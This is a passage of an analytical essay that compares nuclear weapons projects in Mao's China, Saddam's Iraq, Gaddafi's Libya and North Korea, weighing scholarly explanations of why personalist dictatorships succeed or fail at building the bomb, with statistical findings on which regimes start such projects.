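Hymans studied China because it looks like a counterexample to his theory. His chapter *How did China's nuclear weapons project succeed?* (2012) calls it a crucial test. China was poor but built a bomb efficiently, and many people in the West concluded that any developing country could do the same. That conclusion was wrong if China succeeded for unusual reasons.

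One reason Hymans gives is Nie himself. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, he describes Nie as a brilliant manager and shrewd political survivor who found ways to protect his scientists and engineers from party interference. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book, Hibbs (2013) says that Nie was free to make good use of his staff's patriotism and professional pride.

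The scientists needed protection. In 1957 the party branded about 300,000 people "rightists" for their opinions and sent many of them to labour camps. Those branded included 167 scientists at the academy, though the nuclear physics institute suffered less than most. A few years later Nie learned that local party committees were treating missile scientists as mere technicians and sending them to work on farms. He drafted a policy called the Fourteen Points, which the party issued in July 1961. It told officials to trust scientists politically and to leave them at least five days of the six-day week for scientific work.

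Hymans's other reason is a split within the party. He accepts that Mao's China was broadly neo-patrimonial, but argues that Mao's faction, which favoured personal rule, competed with a more rule-minded one around Liu Shaoqi, who became head of state in 1959. In his account, the project made exceptional progress when Liu's faction was stronger and ran into trouble when Mao's was.

| Years | Politics | Nuclear weapons |
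|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Leaders broadly agree on industrial development | Decision to build a bomb; Soviet training and research equipment |
| 1958–60 | Mao's Great Leap Forward | Construction of the main plants; Soviet help ends |
| 1961–65 | Liu and his allies repair the economy | First atomic bomb; hydrogen bomb design |
| 1966–71 | Mao's Cultural Revolution | Hydrogen bomb test, then slower testing |

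The dates fit Hymans's account fairly well, but they also fit an ordinary construction schedule. Builders started the Lanzhou plant in 1958 and lost their Soviet advisers two years later, so the plant might have begun production in the early 1960s under either faction. Hibbs counts about five years to the first test, but the test came nearly ten years after the decision of January 1955. Counted from that decision, China took more than twice as long as the Soviet Union did after Stalin's order.

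Personal connections also helped the scientists at times. Gu Yu, who ran the academy's office for advanced weapons and satellites, was married to one of Mao's secretaries. When 200 million yuan promised for satellite work failed to arrive, she used her connections to get it. In 1960 she won the academy a place among the four organisations with first claim on scarce materials. A rule-bound state would not have needed her help, but in Mao's China, where resources depended on connections, a project with the right ones could do well.

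Party leaders still supervised the project closely, despite Nie's protection. According to a book extract in ThePrint, when bad weather threatened the 1964 test, Zhou agreed to a delay and then sent the report to Mao, Liu and six others for review. But this supervision concerned the date of the test, while Hymans objects to leaders who try to direct the technical work.

### The Cultural Revolution

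In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution against party officials and intellectuals he suspected of abandoning the revolution. Liu lost power and died in custody in 1969. At the academy, rebels stopped almost all research within months. Wang reports that they attacked 131 of its 170 senior scientists in the Beijing area, and that 106 of the academy's scientists died because of political repression. Radicals also attacked Einstein's theories of relativity, as ideologues in Germany and the Soviet Union had done.

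Zhou and Nie moved the academy's weapons institutes under military control to protect them, but the campaign soon reached the military. In June 1968 attackers beat to death Yao Tongbin, a metallurgist with a British doctorate who directed work on materials for missiles and spacecraft. Zhou then ordered armed guards for several hundred scientists and engineers. Nie could no longer protect them, because rebels were denouncing him for the Fourteen Points and for his "blind trust" in experts. He had to confess to Mao in writing that he had encouraged scientists more than he had criticised them.

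Historians disagree about how badly the nuclear scientists suffered. Wang says only people who worked on nuclear weapons escaped the worst of the violence. Tong Zhao writes that between 1969 and 1971 about 80 per cent of managers and 90 per cent of senior and mid-level scientists and technicians at the nuclear weapons sites were persecuted. He adds that the persecution killed the director of the Qinghai base and many of the project's ablest experts. Zhao gives no source for the percentages, and "persecution" could mean anything from a hostile meeting to a killing. The accounts may also describe different years, since the measures Wang describes date from before 1969.

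The damage to the weapons themselves is harder to measure. China tested its hydrogen bomb a year into the Cultural Revolution, but Yu Min's group had found the main idea in 1965, before it began. China held five nuclear tests in 1966 and 1967, then only five in the next four years. Some slowing was natural after such a success, so the count is weak evidence of harm.

China's submarine-launched missile had a much worse record than the bomb. The bomb's designers had finished most of their work before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, but development of the missile only started in 1967. China first launched the missile from under water in 1982 and did not succeed from a nuclear-powered submarine until 1988. The United States had developed Polaris, its first missile of this kind, in less than four years.

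### Kampani's objections and Hymans's reply

In a roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Kampani argues that politicians interfered more with the bomb project in Mao's China than in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, yet China succeeded and Iraq failed. He concludes that a neo-patrimonial state can complete a very complex technical project. He thinks China did better because its scientists worked more professionally than Iraq's, regardless of what was happening in the government.

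Hymans replied that the label "neo-patrimonial" hides the contest between Mao's faction and Liu's, and that Nie's skill made up for some of the damage. This answers part of the objection. The Fourteen Points are evidence, independent of the project's success, that Liu's faction was rule-minded, because the party issued them three years before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. But the reply still depends heavily on Nie's talent, and another dictatorship might not have someone as skilled, or might purge him sooner.

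Kampani also finds it odd that work on the submarine missile remained slow after Mao's death in 1976, when China had stronger institutions and easier access to foreign technology. If Mao's personal rule had caused the delay, the work should have sped up. Hymans does not discuss the missile in his reply.

Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, put the economy ahead of the armed forces, which may explain much of the delay. Tong Zhao notes that Deng's government did not spend enough to ensure that China's only intercontinental missile could reliably reach the United States, and that in 1985 Deng told the military to be patient. If this explanation is right, good institutions were not enough without a leader who badly wanted the weapon, as Fuhrmann's criticism of Hymans would suggest. Mao may still have been responsible for part of the delay, because the Cultural Revolution disrupted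 university teaching for a decade and probably left the missile's designers short of young engineers well into the 1980s.

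## Iraq, Libya and North Korea

Saddam Hussein in Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi in Libya and the Kim family in North Korea were all personalist dictators who tried to build nuclear weapons. Saddam and Gaddafi failed despite having oil money. The Kims, who ruled a much poorer country, tested their first bomb in 2006 and a far more powerful one in 2017.

Scholars disagree about why Iraq and Libya failed to build a bomb. Hymans blames politicians who bullied their scientists. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, thinks both rulers had weakened their states so much that they could not monitor the scientists, and that neither made the bomb his top priority. Kampani points to limited industry and bad decisions by the scientists. North Korea is a test of all these explanations because its rulers had as few limits on their power as Saddam and still got the bomb.

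### Iraq and the 1981 strike

Saddam headed Iraq's atomic energy commission from 1973 to 1979, before he became president, and sponsored its purchases abroad, according to *Nuclear*, part of the report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion. The most important purchase was a French research reactor called Osirak. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, and destroyed it in an air strike in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start up.

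The strike seems to have created the project that Israel feared. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that it set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, although it forced Iraq onto a slower and harder route. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her evidence that Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting until then, and that Osirak was badly suited to making weapons material. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led the programme in the 1980s, told international inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the attack. The dates support him, though he had an obvious interest in presenting his work as a response to aggression.

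Jafar was under house arrest at the time. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) explains that Saddam had been dismissing and jailing scientists and officials, and that Jafar had objected to the imprisonment of a colleague. Saddam released Jafar immediately after the strike and put him back in charge. The arrests had demoralised the scientists, but Hymans thinks the attack stirred their national pride, so that they worked well together for a few years.

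The project began small. An office for enrichment research opened in January 1982 with at most several hundred staff. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq took serious steps towards a nuclear industry only near the end of its war with Iran, which lasted until 1988. Iraq said that it formally decided to build weapons in 1988 and hoped to have the first by the summer of 1991, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* by David Albright (1997), who took part in the inspections that later uncovered the project.

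| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1981 | Israel destroys the Osirak reactor |
| January 1982 | The secret enrichment office opens |
| 1985 | Leading scientists promise Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 |
| August 1987 | One research team moves to Hussein Kamel's organisation |
| Late 1987 | Construction of the first large enrichment plant begins |
| November 1988 | The rest of the project passes to Kamel's ministry |
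| August 1990 | Iraq invades Kuwait and starts a crash programme |
| January 1991 | American-led bombing stops most of the work |

### Hussein Kamel takes over

In 1985, Iraq's nuclear scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. According to *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016), they realised two years later that they would miss the date. They shouted at one another and reorganised the project, but nobody would tell Saddam. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, run by Hussein Kamel, Saddam's cousin and son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the nuclear project.

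In Hymans's account, Kamel did almost everything a manager of scientists should avoid. He set impossible deadlines, made teams compete and repeat one another's work, and demanded technical changes that made earlier work useless. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led one of the enrichment teams, how long it would take to get a first machine running. Obeidi thought two years but was afraid to say so, so he said one year. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive part cracked on its first test run.

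Kamel's control grew more gradually than this story suggests. In August 1987 only Obeidi's team moved to Kamel, who had no authority over Jafar. Kamel took over nearly all the rest in November 1988, so he controlled almost the whole project for only a little over two years before the bombing. His bullying therefore cannot explain why the scientists had achieved so little in the six years before he took over. The Iraq Survey Group and Albright also both report that Iraq began building its largest plant for its main enrichment method in late 1987 and was still fitting it out in 1991. This conflicts with Hibbs's summary of Hymans's book, which says that from May 1987 Kamel abruptly dropped that method in favour of another.

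Kamel also brought the project foreign help, which it badly needed. Saddam had forbidden the scientists to seek sensitive help abroad, but Kamel ignored him. Kamel's weapons buyers already knew German businessmen, who introduced Obeidi's team to German specialists. Albright considers the specialists' help from 1988 to 1990 the key to the team's steady progress. Hymans stresses the downside, since Kamel bought so openly that foreign governments began to notice. Both effects were real, and without Kamel or his suppliers, the project might have gone more smoothly but no faster.

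### How close Iraq came

By early 1991 Iraq had spent about $1 billion on the work and employed several thousand people. It had many well-equipped secret buildings, some of which astonished inspectors after the war. But its largest plant had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium, and Obeidi's team was running a single machine on a test stand. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign that Iraq had ever made more than a few grams of material usable in a weapon.

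Iraq's one shortcut was its highly enriched research-reactor fuel, which international inspectors checked regularly. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to divert this fuel and build a single bomb within six months. The crash programme was already several months behind when the bombing began. The inspectors later judged that Iraq could not have finished an explosive device before the summer of 1991 or the end of that year, and that a missile warhead would have taken much longer.

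Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how close Iraq came to building nuclear weapons. Hymans says the project had already crumbled from within and calls the near miss a myth. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Their disagreement is narrower than it seems, because Hymans accepts that a well-motivated team could have finished a weapon in a couple of years with Iraq's equipment. He doubts that Iraq had such a team, since years of coercion had left its scientists exhausted, cynical and divided.

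Her date is plausible but optimistic. The largest plant was at least a year behind schedule by August 1990, and Albright expected its first useful output in 1992 at the earliest. To meet her date, Iraq would also have had to keep its German suppliers and avoid discovery. Even so, nine years is not unreasonably long for a project of this kind. China needed nearly ten years from its decision to its first test, with far more Soviet help than Iraq received from any source.

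Hymans also plays down the damage the war did to Iraq's nuclear programme. He writes that American bombs mostly missed the nuclear sites, but the Iraq Survey Group found that the bombing hit nearly all the key ones and largely destroyed both big enrichment plants. Two sites belonging to Obeidi's programme escaped. Inspectors then demolished more than 50,000 square metres of buildings. Bad management had delayed the Iraqi bomb, but foreign armies and inspectors ended the project.

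### Libya, 1970 to 2003

Gaddafi took power in 1969. By most accounts he sent his deputy to Beijing the following year to ask whether China would sell him a bomb, and Zhou Enlai politely refused. Libya then spent three decades trying to make one. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor, but the Libyans could not filter its cooling water, and sand clogged the pipes.

Libya's nuclear programme struggled to find staff and get them to work. The country had about two million inhabitants in 1970 and very few scientists, so it hired foreigners, including many Egyptians. When Libya and Egypt fought a brief war in 1977, some of the Egyptians went on strike and apparently won better conditions. Libyan staff were no more dependable. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer writes that some stayed at home because they disliked the commute,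 while others had taken second jobs because their pay was so low. Laboratories were empty while the programme was supposed to be growing. The regime could hardly dismiss the absent staff, because it had nobody to replace them.

In Libya, telephones, photocopiers and costly laboratory instruments failed, and nobody could repair the instruments. Technicians left others in their boxes because they feared that the unsteady electricity supply would ruin them. Libyan scientists spent the 1980s trying to build enrichment machines but produced none that worked.

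In the late 1990s Libya turned to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology through a private network. Most estimates of what it paid him start at around $100 million. Nobody has published reliable figures for the total cost of Libya's effort or the size of its staff. Hymans reports that Libya bought all the items Khan had to offer but could not, in the words of a 2005 American government report, "put them together and make them work". Inspectors later found much of the equipment still in its original packing crates.

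Gaddafi gave up the project on 19 December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Over the following year, Libya let officials into ten previously undeclared nuclear sites, and they removed or destroyed all the key components, according to *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004). At a seminar held by VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer said the Libyan authorities had once believed they were only five years from a bomb, and called that belief unrealistic.

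### Too much interference or too little supervision

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that personal rule damaged the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear projects. Hymans blames interference from the top, but Braut-Hegghammer found that scientists ran both projects with little interference most of the time, and that the rulers did not know how the work was going. Saddam suspected his scientists were not telling him everything, but he had no institution that could audit them.

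If Hymans is right, a dictator who wants a bomb should leave his experts alone to work. Braut-Hegghammer's account suggests that this would let a failing project go on failing for years, and that the dictator needs competent reviewers who do not depend on the project's leaders. Roosevelt's officials could ask the National Academy of Sciences for such reviews in 1941, and Beria could check his physicists' work against stolen American documents. Saddam had nothing comparable, and a vague promise his scientists made in 1985 protected them from serious challenge for two more years.

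In Iraq each explanation fits a different period. From 1981 to 1987 Saddam largely left the scientists alone, and they made slow progress and hid how slow it was. From 1988 Kamel interfered constantly. The two problems also made each other worse. Obeidi gave Kamel a false estimate because he was afraid, and Kamel responded with an absurd deadline because he could not judge the work himself. Saddam had sent Kamel to get honest results, but Kamel misled him too. In the autumn of 1990 he falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons.

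It is harder to tell how frightened the scientists were. Braut-Hegghammer notes that Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays but never carried out the threat. She adds that Iraqi scientists stuck with the technologies they preferred even when these produced no results, which suggests they were not completely cowed. But several of them had seen colleagues go to prison before 1981, and they had no reason to assume that Kamel was bluffing.

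The fear and bullying that Hymans describes in Iraq do not explain why Libya's project failed. Libyan staff skipped work because of the commute, which suggests they were not terrified. There is little evidence that Gaddafi interfered in technical matters or that anyone drove the staff too hard. But the project clearly lacked two of Hymans's other conditions for success (ample resources for the workers and an emotional commitment to the goal), and his wider argument about badly institutionalised states holds up well.

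Braut-Hegghammer attributes the contrast to how each ruler weakened his state. Saddam fragmented his by creating many agencies that competed with and blamed one another, and his nuclear scientists spent whole days in meetings arguing over who was responsible for delays. Gaddafi dismantled most of Libya's institutions in the 1970s, during his own "Cultural Revolution", to create what she calls a "stateless state". A fragmented state can still build factories, as Iraq did, but Libya could barely maintain the ones it bought.

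This is the most convincing explanation because it accounts for both failures and for the difference between the two countries. Its weakness is that Braut-Hegghammer also believes Iraq would probably have succeeded by the mid-1990s. If so, a fragmented state under a personalist dictator could have built a bomb in about fifteen years, and Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait prevented Iraq from doing so.

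### Whether the rulers wanted it enough

VCDNP's summary of the seminar gives a simpler main reason for both failures: neither ruler made the bomb his top priority. Saddam was fighting Iran for most of the 1980s. Gaddafi worried about rival factions and growing opposition at home. During the 1990s he also wanted to bring Libya back into the world economy, which meant better relations with the governments most opposed to his having a bomb. Both men also spent heavily on ordinary weapons and domestic reforms, and had to choose between them when oil revenue fell.

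Iraq's spending supports her view. The country earned roughly $10 billion a year from oil in most years of the 1980s, so spending $1 billion on the bomb over a decade would have taken only about 1 per cent of its oil revenue. Mao's China spent about 1 per cent of its national output on the bomb during a famine. Some estimates of Iraq's spending are several times higher than $1 billion, but even by those estimates Saddam spent far more on the war with Iran.

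Hymans thinks arguments of this kind reverse cause and effect, because leaders lose interest in projects that are already going badly. Libya is a fair example. Peck, drawing on Braut-Hegghammer's book, writes that the government reviewed the costs and benefits of the bomb several times in the late 1980s and 1990s, and that officials came to see nuclear weapons as a passive deterrent with no positive use. They had good reason to conclude this after two decades without results. Yet Gaddafi then bought Khan's equipment, which suggests he had not entirely lost interest.

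Hymans's objection is weaker for Iraq in 1990, because no failure by the scientists forced Saddam to invade Kuwait. The nuclear project was progressing faster than ever before, and he invaded anyway, apparently because of Iraq's money troubles. A ruler who cared most about the bomb would have waited, though Saddam may have misjudged the risk of war or been unclear about his own priorities.

### Industry and the scientists' choices

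Kampani doubts that interference from above explains much of Iraq's failure. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, he says Hymans ignores Iraq's shortage of technical manpower and its weak industry. He also blames Jafar, whose management he calls authoritarian. Jafar kept his teams from sharing information and insisted on his own version of an important piece of equipment, although the Americans had already shown that another worked. If Kampani is right, one scientist's bad judgement can make a project fail in a democracy as well as in a dictatorship.

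Iraq was short of skilled and experienced nuclear staff more than it was short of people. Albright cites an American intelligence estimate that the country still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians in 1993, but says only a few hundred of them were really important. Jafar and many senior staff had studied in Britain or other Western countries. Iraq's weak industry was a more serious constraint. Iraq chose its first enrichment method partly because inexperienced engineers could manage it, hired a Yugoslav company to build its first large plant, and relied on Germans for its more advanced machines.

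Kampani's explanation fits Libya better than it fits Iraq, though he did not discuss Libya in the roundtable. Libya had too few scientists, hardly any industry and an unreliable electricity supply. Of the countries examined so far, it was by far the smallest and the only one where weak education was probably decisive. Gaddafi made matters worse, but a democratic Libya with two million people and a handful of physicists could not have built a bomb quickly either.

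Kampani's best argument compares Iraqi weapons programmes under the same ruler. Saddam's Iraq produced chemical weapons on a large scale and extended the range of its Soviet missiles far enough to hit Tehran. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* records Saddam's belief that the chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground attacks and that the missiles had broken Tehran's will to fight. Kampani argues that if personal rule ruined complicated weapons projects, it should have ruined these too. Kamel's organisation also ran the missile work, which succeeded despite his bullying.

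The answer probably lies in the tasks themselves. Iraq began with working Soviet missiles, and chemical weapons rely on an industry much like the one that makes pesticides. Iraq's engineers could test both and quickly correct faults, as the V-2's builders did with their rockets. Scientists at an enrichment plant can hide failure for years because outsiders can't easily tell whether the work is on course. This supports Braut-Hegghammer's argument about supervision more than Kampani's about industry.

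Iraq's regime damaged even its successful weapons programmes. Iraq Survey Group (2004) reports that at some point after the mid-1980s, officials began choosing staff for the biological weapons programme more for loyalty than for skill. One senior scientist also recalled a 1990s scheme, possibly Kamel's idea, that selected graduate students for their loyalty to the regime. This is the kind of damage that Hymans expects, and it would have grown worse as those students replaced the older scientists. A dictatorship can therefore rely on its existing experts for some years while failing to train equally skilled successors.

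### North Korea's long path

North Korea started earlier than Iraq or Libya and had better teachers. In 1956 it joined the Soviet bloc's nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, where a few hundred of its specialists trained over the following decades. The Soviet Union also supplied a small research reactor, which began running at Yongbyon, north of the capital, in 1965. But neither the Soviet Union nor China wanted North Korea to have a bomb. Kim Il Sung, the regime's founder, reportedly asked Mao to share the technology after China's first test, but Mao refused.

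North Korean engineers then built a larger reactor themselves, which started up in 1986. Their plutonium work was well advanced by the early 1990s, when international inspectors discovered that the government had not declared all of it. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea stopped producing plutonium in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

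The length of North Korea's project depends on when one starts counting. Hymans told Keck in 2012 that the country had been trying for at least 30 years and probably more like 50. If the project began with work on the larger reactor, around 1980, the first test came about 26 years later. Eight of those years fell under the freeze, which was the result of diplomacy rather than bad management. The remaining 18 or so years are still more than four times as many as Stalin needed and nearly twice as many as Mao needed.

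North Korea had a famine during the freeze. The collapse of the Soviet Union had ended the supply of cheap fuel and fertiliser on which the country's farming depended, and floods in 1995 made the food shortage worse. Careful estimates of the deaths range from about 600,000 to one million, out of some 22 million people. The government relied on foreign food aid and cut its commercial food imports as the aid arrived, which left it with more foreign currency for other purposes. It fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998, before the famine was clearly over.

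Nobody outside the North Korean government knows what its bomb cost. South Korean estimates for the whole nuclear programme have ranged from about $1 billion to about $3 billion. Way and Weeks cite an estimate of $700 million a year, which would exceed the lower total in less than two years, so the two estimates almost certainly cover different things. North Korea pays its workers almost nothing and can order soldiers to dig tunnels, so any dollar figure understates what its people gave up.

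### A selected elite and foreign suppliers

North Korea teaches nearly all its children to read. It also selects a small number of gifted pupils for special secondary schools, first opened in the mid-1980s, that concentrate on mathematics and science. The best graduates go on to a few universities in and around Pyongyang, and some then go to Yongbyon, which has its own physics college. Family background limits who can enter, because the state classifies citizens by the political record of their parents and grandparents, and this must waste a good deal of talent.

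The system nevertheless finds very able people. North Korea came fourth in the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils, behind the United States, China and South Korea. The results of a six-person team don't show how good a country's schools are in general, but a weapons project also recruits from the most able, and North Korea's project has a scientific staff of only several thousand, by outside estimates.

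The Kims also took care of the people they selected. Kim Jong Un, who came to power at the end of 2011, built new apartment blocks for scientists in Pyongyang and appeared with them in public after successful tests. When a satellite launch failed in April 2012, state television admitted it, which was almost unheard of. Weapons engineers seem to have kept their jobs after later failures. If they did, Kim gave them resources, national honour and some freedom to fail, which is close to what Hymans recommends. But the evidence comes mainly from state media, which would not report a secret execution.

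North Korea acquired from abroad the technology it could not make itself. It obtained Soviet-designed missiles from Egypt around 1980, copied them, and later sold its own versions to other countries. In the 1990s Khan supplied enrichment equipment, probably in exchange for missile technology. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The country had built it without foreign governments knowing how far the work had progressed.

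Khan sold similar equipment to Libya and North Korea. The Libyans left much of it in crates, while the North Koreans built a plant. Both countries were personalist dictatorships under sanctions. Libya was much richer, but it lacked engineers, machine shops and a state that could make people turn up for work, all of which North Korea had. Hymans argues that foreign help benefits a well-run project far more than a badly run one. By that standard, North Korea's project was reasonably well run.

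### The tests and the arsenal

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests. Outsiders estimate the force of each test from the earthquake it caused, and the estimates differ widely because they depend on the rock and the depth of the explosion.

| Test | Estimated force, in thousands of tonnes of TNT |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | Less than 1 |
| May 2009 | About 2 to 5 |
| February 2013 | About 6 to 16 |
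| January 2016 | About 6 to 16 |
| September 2016 | About 10 to 25 |
| September 2017 | About 50 to 250 |

The 2006 explosion was a partial failure, since it was smaller than North Korea had told China to expect, which was the equivalent of about 4,000 tonnes of TNT. The 2017 test was at least three times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and perhaps more than fifteen times. North Korea said that it was a hydrogen bomb. Outside experts cannot confirm this from earthquake records alone, but the size of the explosion fits the claim. The country also launched three intercontinental missiles that year. They flew almost straight up and came down in the sea near Japan, so they did not show that a warhead would survive a full-length flight. But the last one appeared to have enough range to reach anywhere in the mainland United States.

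The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough fissile material for up to 40 more. That would be the smallest of the world's nine nuclear arsenals. All such estimates depend on guesses about how much uranium the country has enriched in plants that no inspector has entered since 2009, so they could be much too high or much too low.

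### The doubts of 2012 and 2013

In the summer of 2012 Hymans told Keck that North Korea had shown only a bare minimum of explosive capacity and no real arsenal. He thought it imprudent to assume without proof that the country had much highly enriched uranium, and he mentioned its embarrassing failure to launch a satellite. In *Botching the Bomb* he wrote that even the 2009 test had not worked properly. In a harsher judgement published in October 2013, Kampani called the country "hugely unsuccessful" at building reliable warheads and accurate long-range missiles.

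These judgements were defensible as descriptions of the record up to that point. American intelligence agencies had credited North Korea with one or two bombs in the 1990s, and the weak test of 2006 suggested that this estimate was too high. But both men were wrong to treat the record as a guide to what would follow. North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012, four months after the interview. In his roundtable reply, Hymans agreed with a fellow reviewer who doubted that states such as Pakistan and North Korea could soon expand or improve their arsenals. Within four years North Korea had tested three more bombs, each at least as powerful as the one before.

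Hymans's theory can explain some of this. He argued that bad institutions make projects slow and prone to failure, and North Korea's project was slow. He could also say that Kim Jong Un managed his scientists better than his father had. But nothing in North Korea's institutions forced Kim to manage them better, so a forecast based on regime type can fail within a few years of a change of ruler.

North Korea is easier to explain with Braut-Hegghammer's account. The Kims kept their state intact, with a large party, army and police apparatus that could find people, move them and make them work, and for decades they put the bomb ahead of almost everything else. Braut-Hegghammer had warned in 2016 that other personalist rulers might prove more determined than Saddam and Gaddafi. Kampani's emphasis on industry also fits. North Korea inherited heavy industry from Japanese colonial rule, rebuilt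 it with Soviet and Chinese help after the Korean War, and was making its own machine tools while Libya was importing telephones. We cannot tell from one success which of these advantages mattered most.

North Korea's program rules out the strong claim that personalist dictatorships cannot build nuclear weapons. The regime built them, and then improved them quickly, despite a starving population, few allies and heavy sanctions. The weaker claim, that such regimes take longer, still stands, but it is based on only three countries and depends partly on what counts as the start of a program.

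North Korea also had more time than Iraq or Libya, and a slow project can still succeed if nobody stops it. Saddam's lasted about nine years before a war ended it, and might have succeeded with another five or ten. The United States considered attacking Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korea's artillery could shell Seoul, the South Korean capital, which helped to deter it. North Korea's government blamed the destruction of Saddam and Gaddafi on the loss of their nuclear programmes, in a 2016 state news report quoted in the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*.

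## All the bomb projects compared

Political scientists have compared all the known bomb projects to see which governments start them and which finish, because the histories of single projects cannot show how often dictatorships succeed or fail. Even by a generous count, fewer than 25 states have ever made a dedicated effort to build the bomb, so one or two cases can change a result.

### Which governments start

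Scholars had reasons to expect that democracy could either discourage or encourage bomb projects. Democracies tend to trust one another, and their openness makes it harder for a few officials and scientists to promote a bomb in private. Citizens' campaigns also restrained some governments in Europe and Japan. But the bomb has been popular in France, India and Pakistan, and politicians who compete for votes can exploit that.

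Early statistical studies found that how democratic a country was had little effect. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) rated countries on a standard scale from autocracy to democracy and found no clear link between a country's rating and whether it explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) found that democracy had a negligible effect on both pursuing the bomb and getting it. Most later studies agreed, although Matthew Kroenig (2009) found that democracies were somewhat more likely to seek the bomb.

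Way and Weeks suspected that these studies had combined two different kinds of dictatorship. If personalist dictators often seek the bomb, while party and military regimes seek it about as rarely as democracies do, an average for all dictatorships will hide the difference.

In their account, such a dictator wants the bomb partly because he has weakened his own army for fear of a coup. Saddam Hussein, for example, restricted communication even between senior officers, which made basic training almost impossible. Foreign governments would also be wary of undermining a nuclear-armed regime, because its weapons might fall into worse hands if it collapsed. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* adds that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost their regimes and their lives, which gives other dictators a personal reason to continue theirs.

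### Measuring the difference

For each year from 1946 to 2009, Way and Weeks recorded whether each country was pursuing the bomb. They dropped countries from the data once they had built one. Scholars disagree about when projects began and ended, so Way and Weeks ran the analysis with two lists of dates.

| Source of the dates | Personalist regimes: share of years spent pursuing the bomb | All other regimes |
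|---|---|---|
| Singh and Way (updated) | 7% | 2.1% |
| Jo and Gartzke | 5.4% | 2.7% |

Personalist regimes might differ from others in ways that also affect interest in the bomb, such as being in a more dangerous region, so Way and Weeks adjusted for the number of neighbours each country had. They left each country's record of conflict out of their main tests because personalist dictators start more conflicts, and adjusting for a result of personal rule would distort the estimate of its effect. Similarly, economists studying how education affects earnings would miss part of the effect if they compared only people in the same occupation, because education leads to better jobs.

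Some versions also adjusted for military and industrial strength and for income per person, and one left out countries with very small economies. In every version, personalist regimes were more likely to be pursuing the bomb, with odds about 5 to 26 times those of other regimes. The result held when Way and Weeks left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. Other dictatorships did not differ reliably from democracies.

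The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but its size is not. The lowest estimates come from the versions with income data, which could not include most of the years after 2000. Those years included the end of Libya's project and North Korea's first test.

Counting years also gives slow projects too much weight. Libya's single decision to seek the bomb led to more than thirty years of pursuit, whereas Stalin's led to about four. A type of regime whose few projects dragged on without success could therefore look keener on the bomb than one that started many and finished them quickly.

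Way and Weeks therefore ran another test that counted only the start of each project. It estimated how likely a country that had not yet begun a project was to start one in a given year. In the simplest version, the chance was 2.49 times as high under personalist rule as under other regimes. Across eight versions, the figure ranged from 2.39 to 3.20.

These estimates are much less certain than those for years of pursuit, because the two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts. Four of the eight estimates narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The margin of error for the 2.49 estimate runs from about 0.9, which would mean slightly fewer starts than under other regimes, to about 6.7.

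All these figures come from a January 2012 draft. Way and Weeks's 2014 article in the *American Journal of Political Science* reaches the same conclusion, though its exact estimates may differ.

### Rebels in office

A leader's past may matter as well as the type of regime. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. Leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion against their own state were about 6.4 times as likely as others to pursue nuclear weapons. The estimate controls for regime type, civil war and whether the leader came to power by irregular means.

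They suggest that former rebels value independence highly, distrust allies' promises of protection and tolerate more risk. Mao fits this description well, as does Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French during the war and later, as president of a democracy, insisted that France needed its own bomb.

Their definition of a rebel includes anyone who tried to overthrow a government, so it covers many personalist dictators who took power in a coup or revolution. Some of the effect that Way and Weeks attribute to personal rule may therefore come from the kind of person who becomes a personal ruler. This makes little difference to a forecast, since the same states would seek the bomb under either explanation. But it means a dictator who inherited power might be less interested in nuclear weapons than one who fought for it.

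### Hymans's 17 projects

Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, compared how long projects took to finish. He started with Singh and Way's original list but removed Argentina, because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project. He added a Yugoslav project that the dictator Josip Broz Tito ordered in 1974, and Syria, whose secret reactor came to light in 2007.

The table uses his dates, which run from the decision to pursue the bomb until the state completed it or gave up. The government column describes the regime in power at the start.

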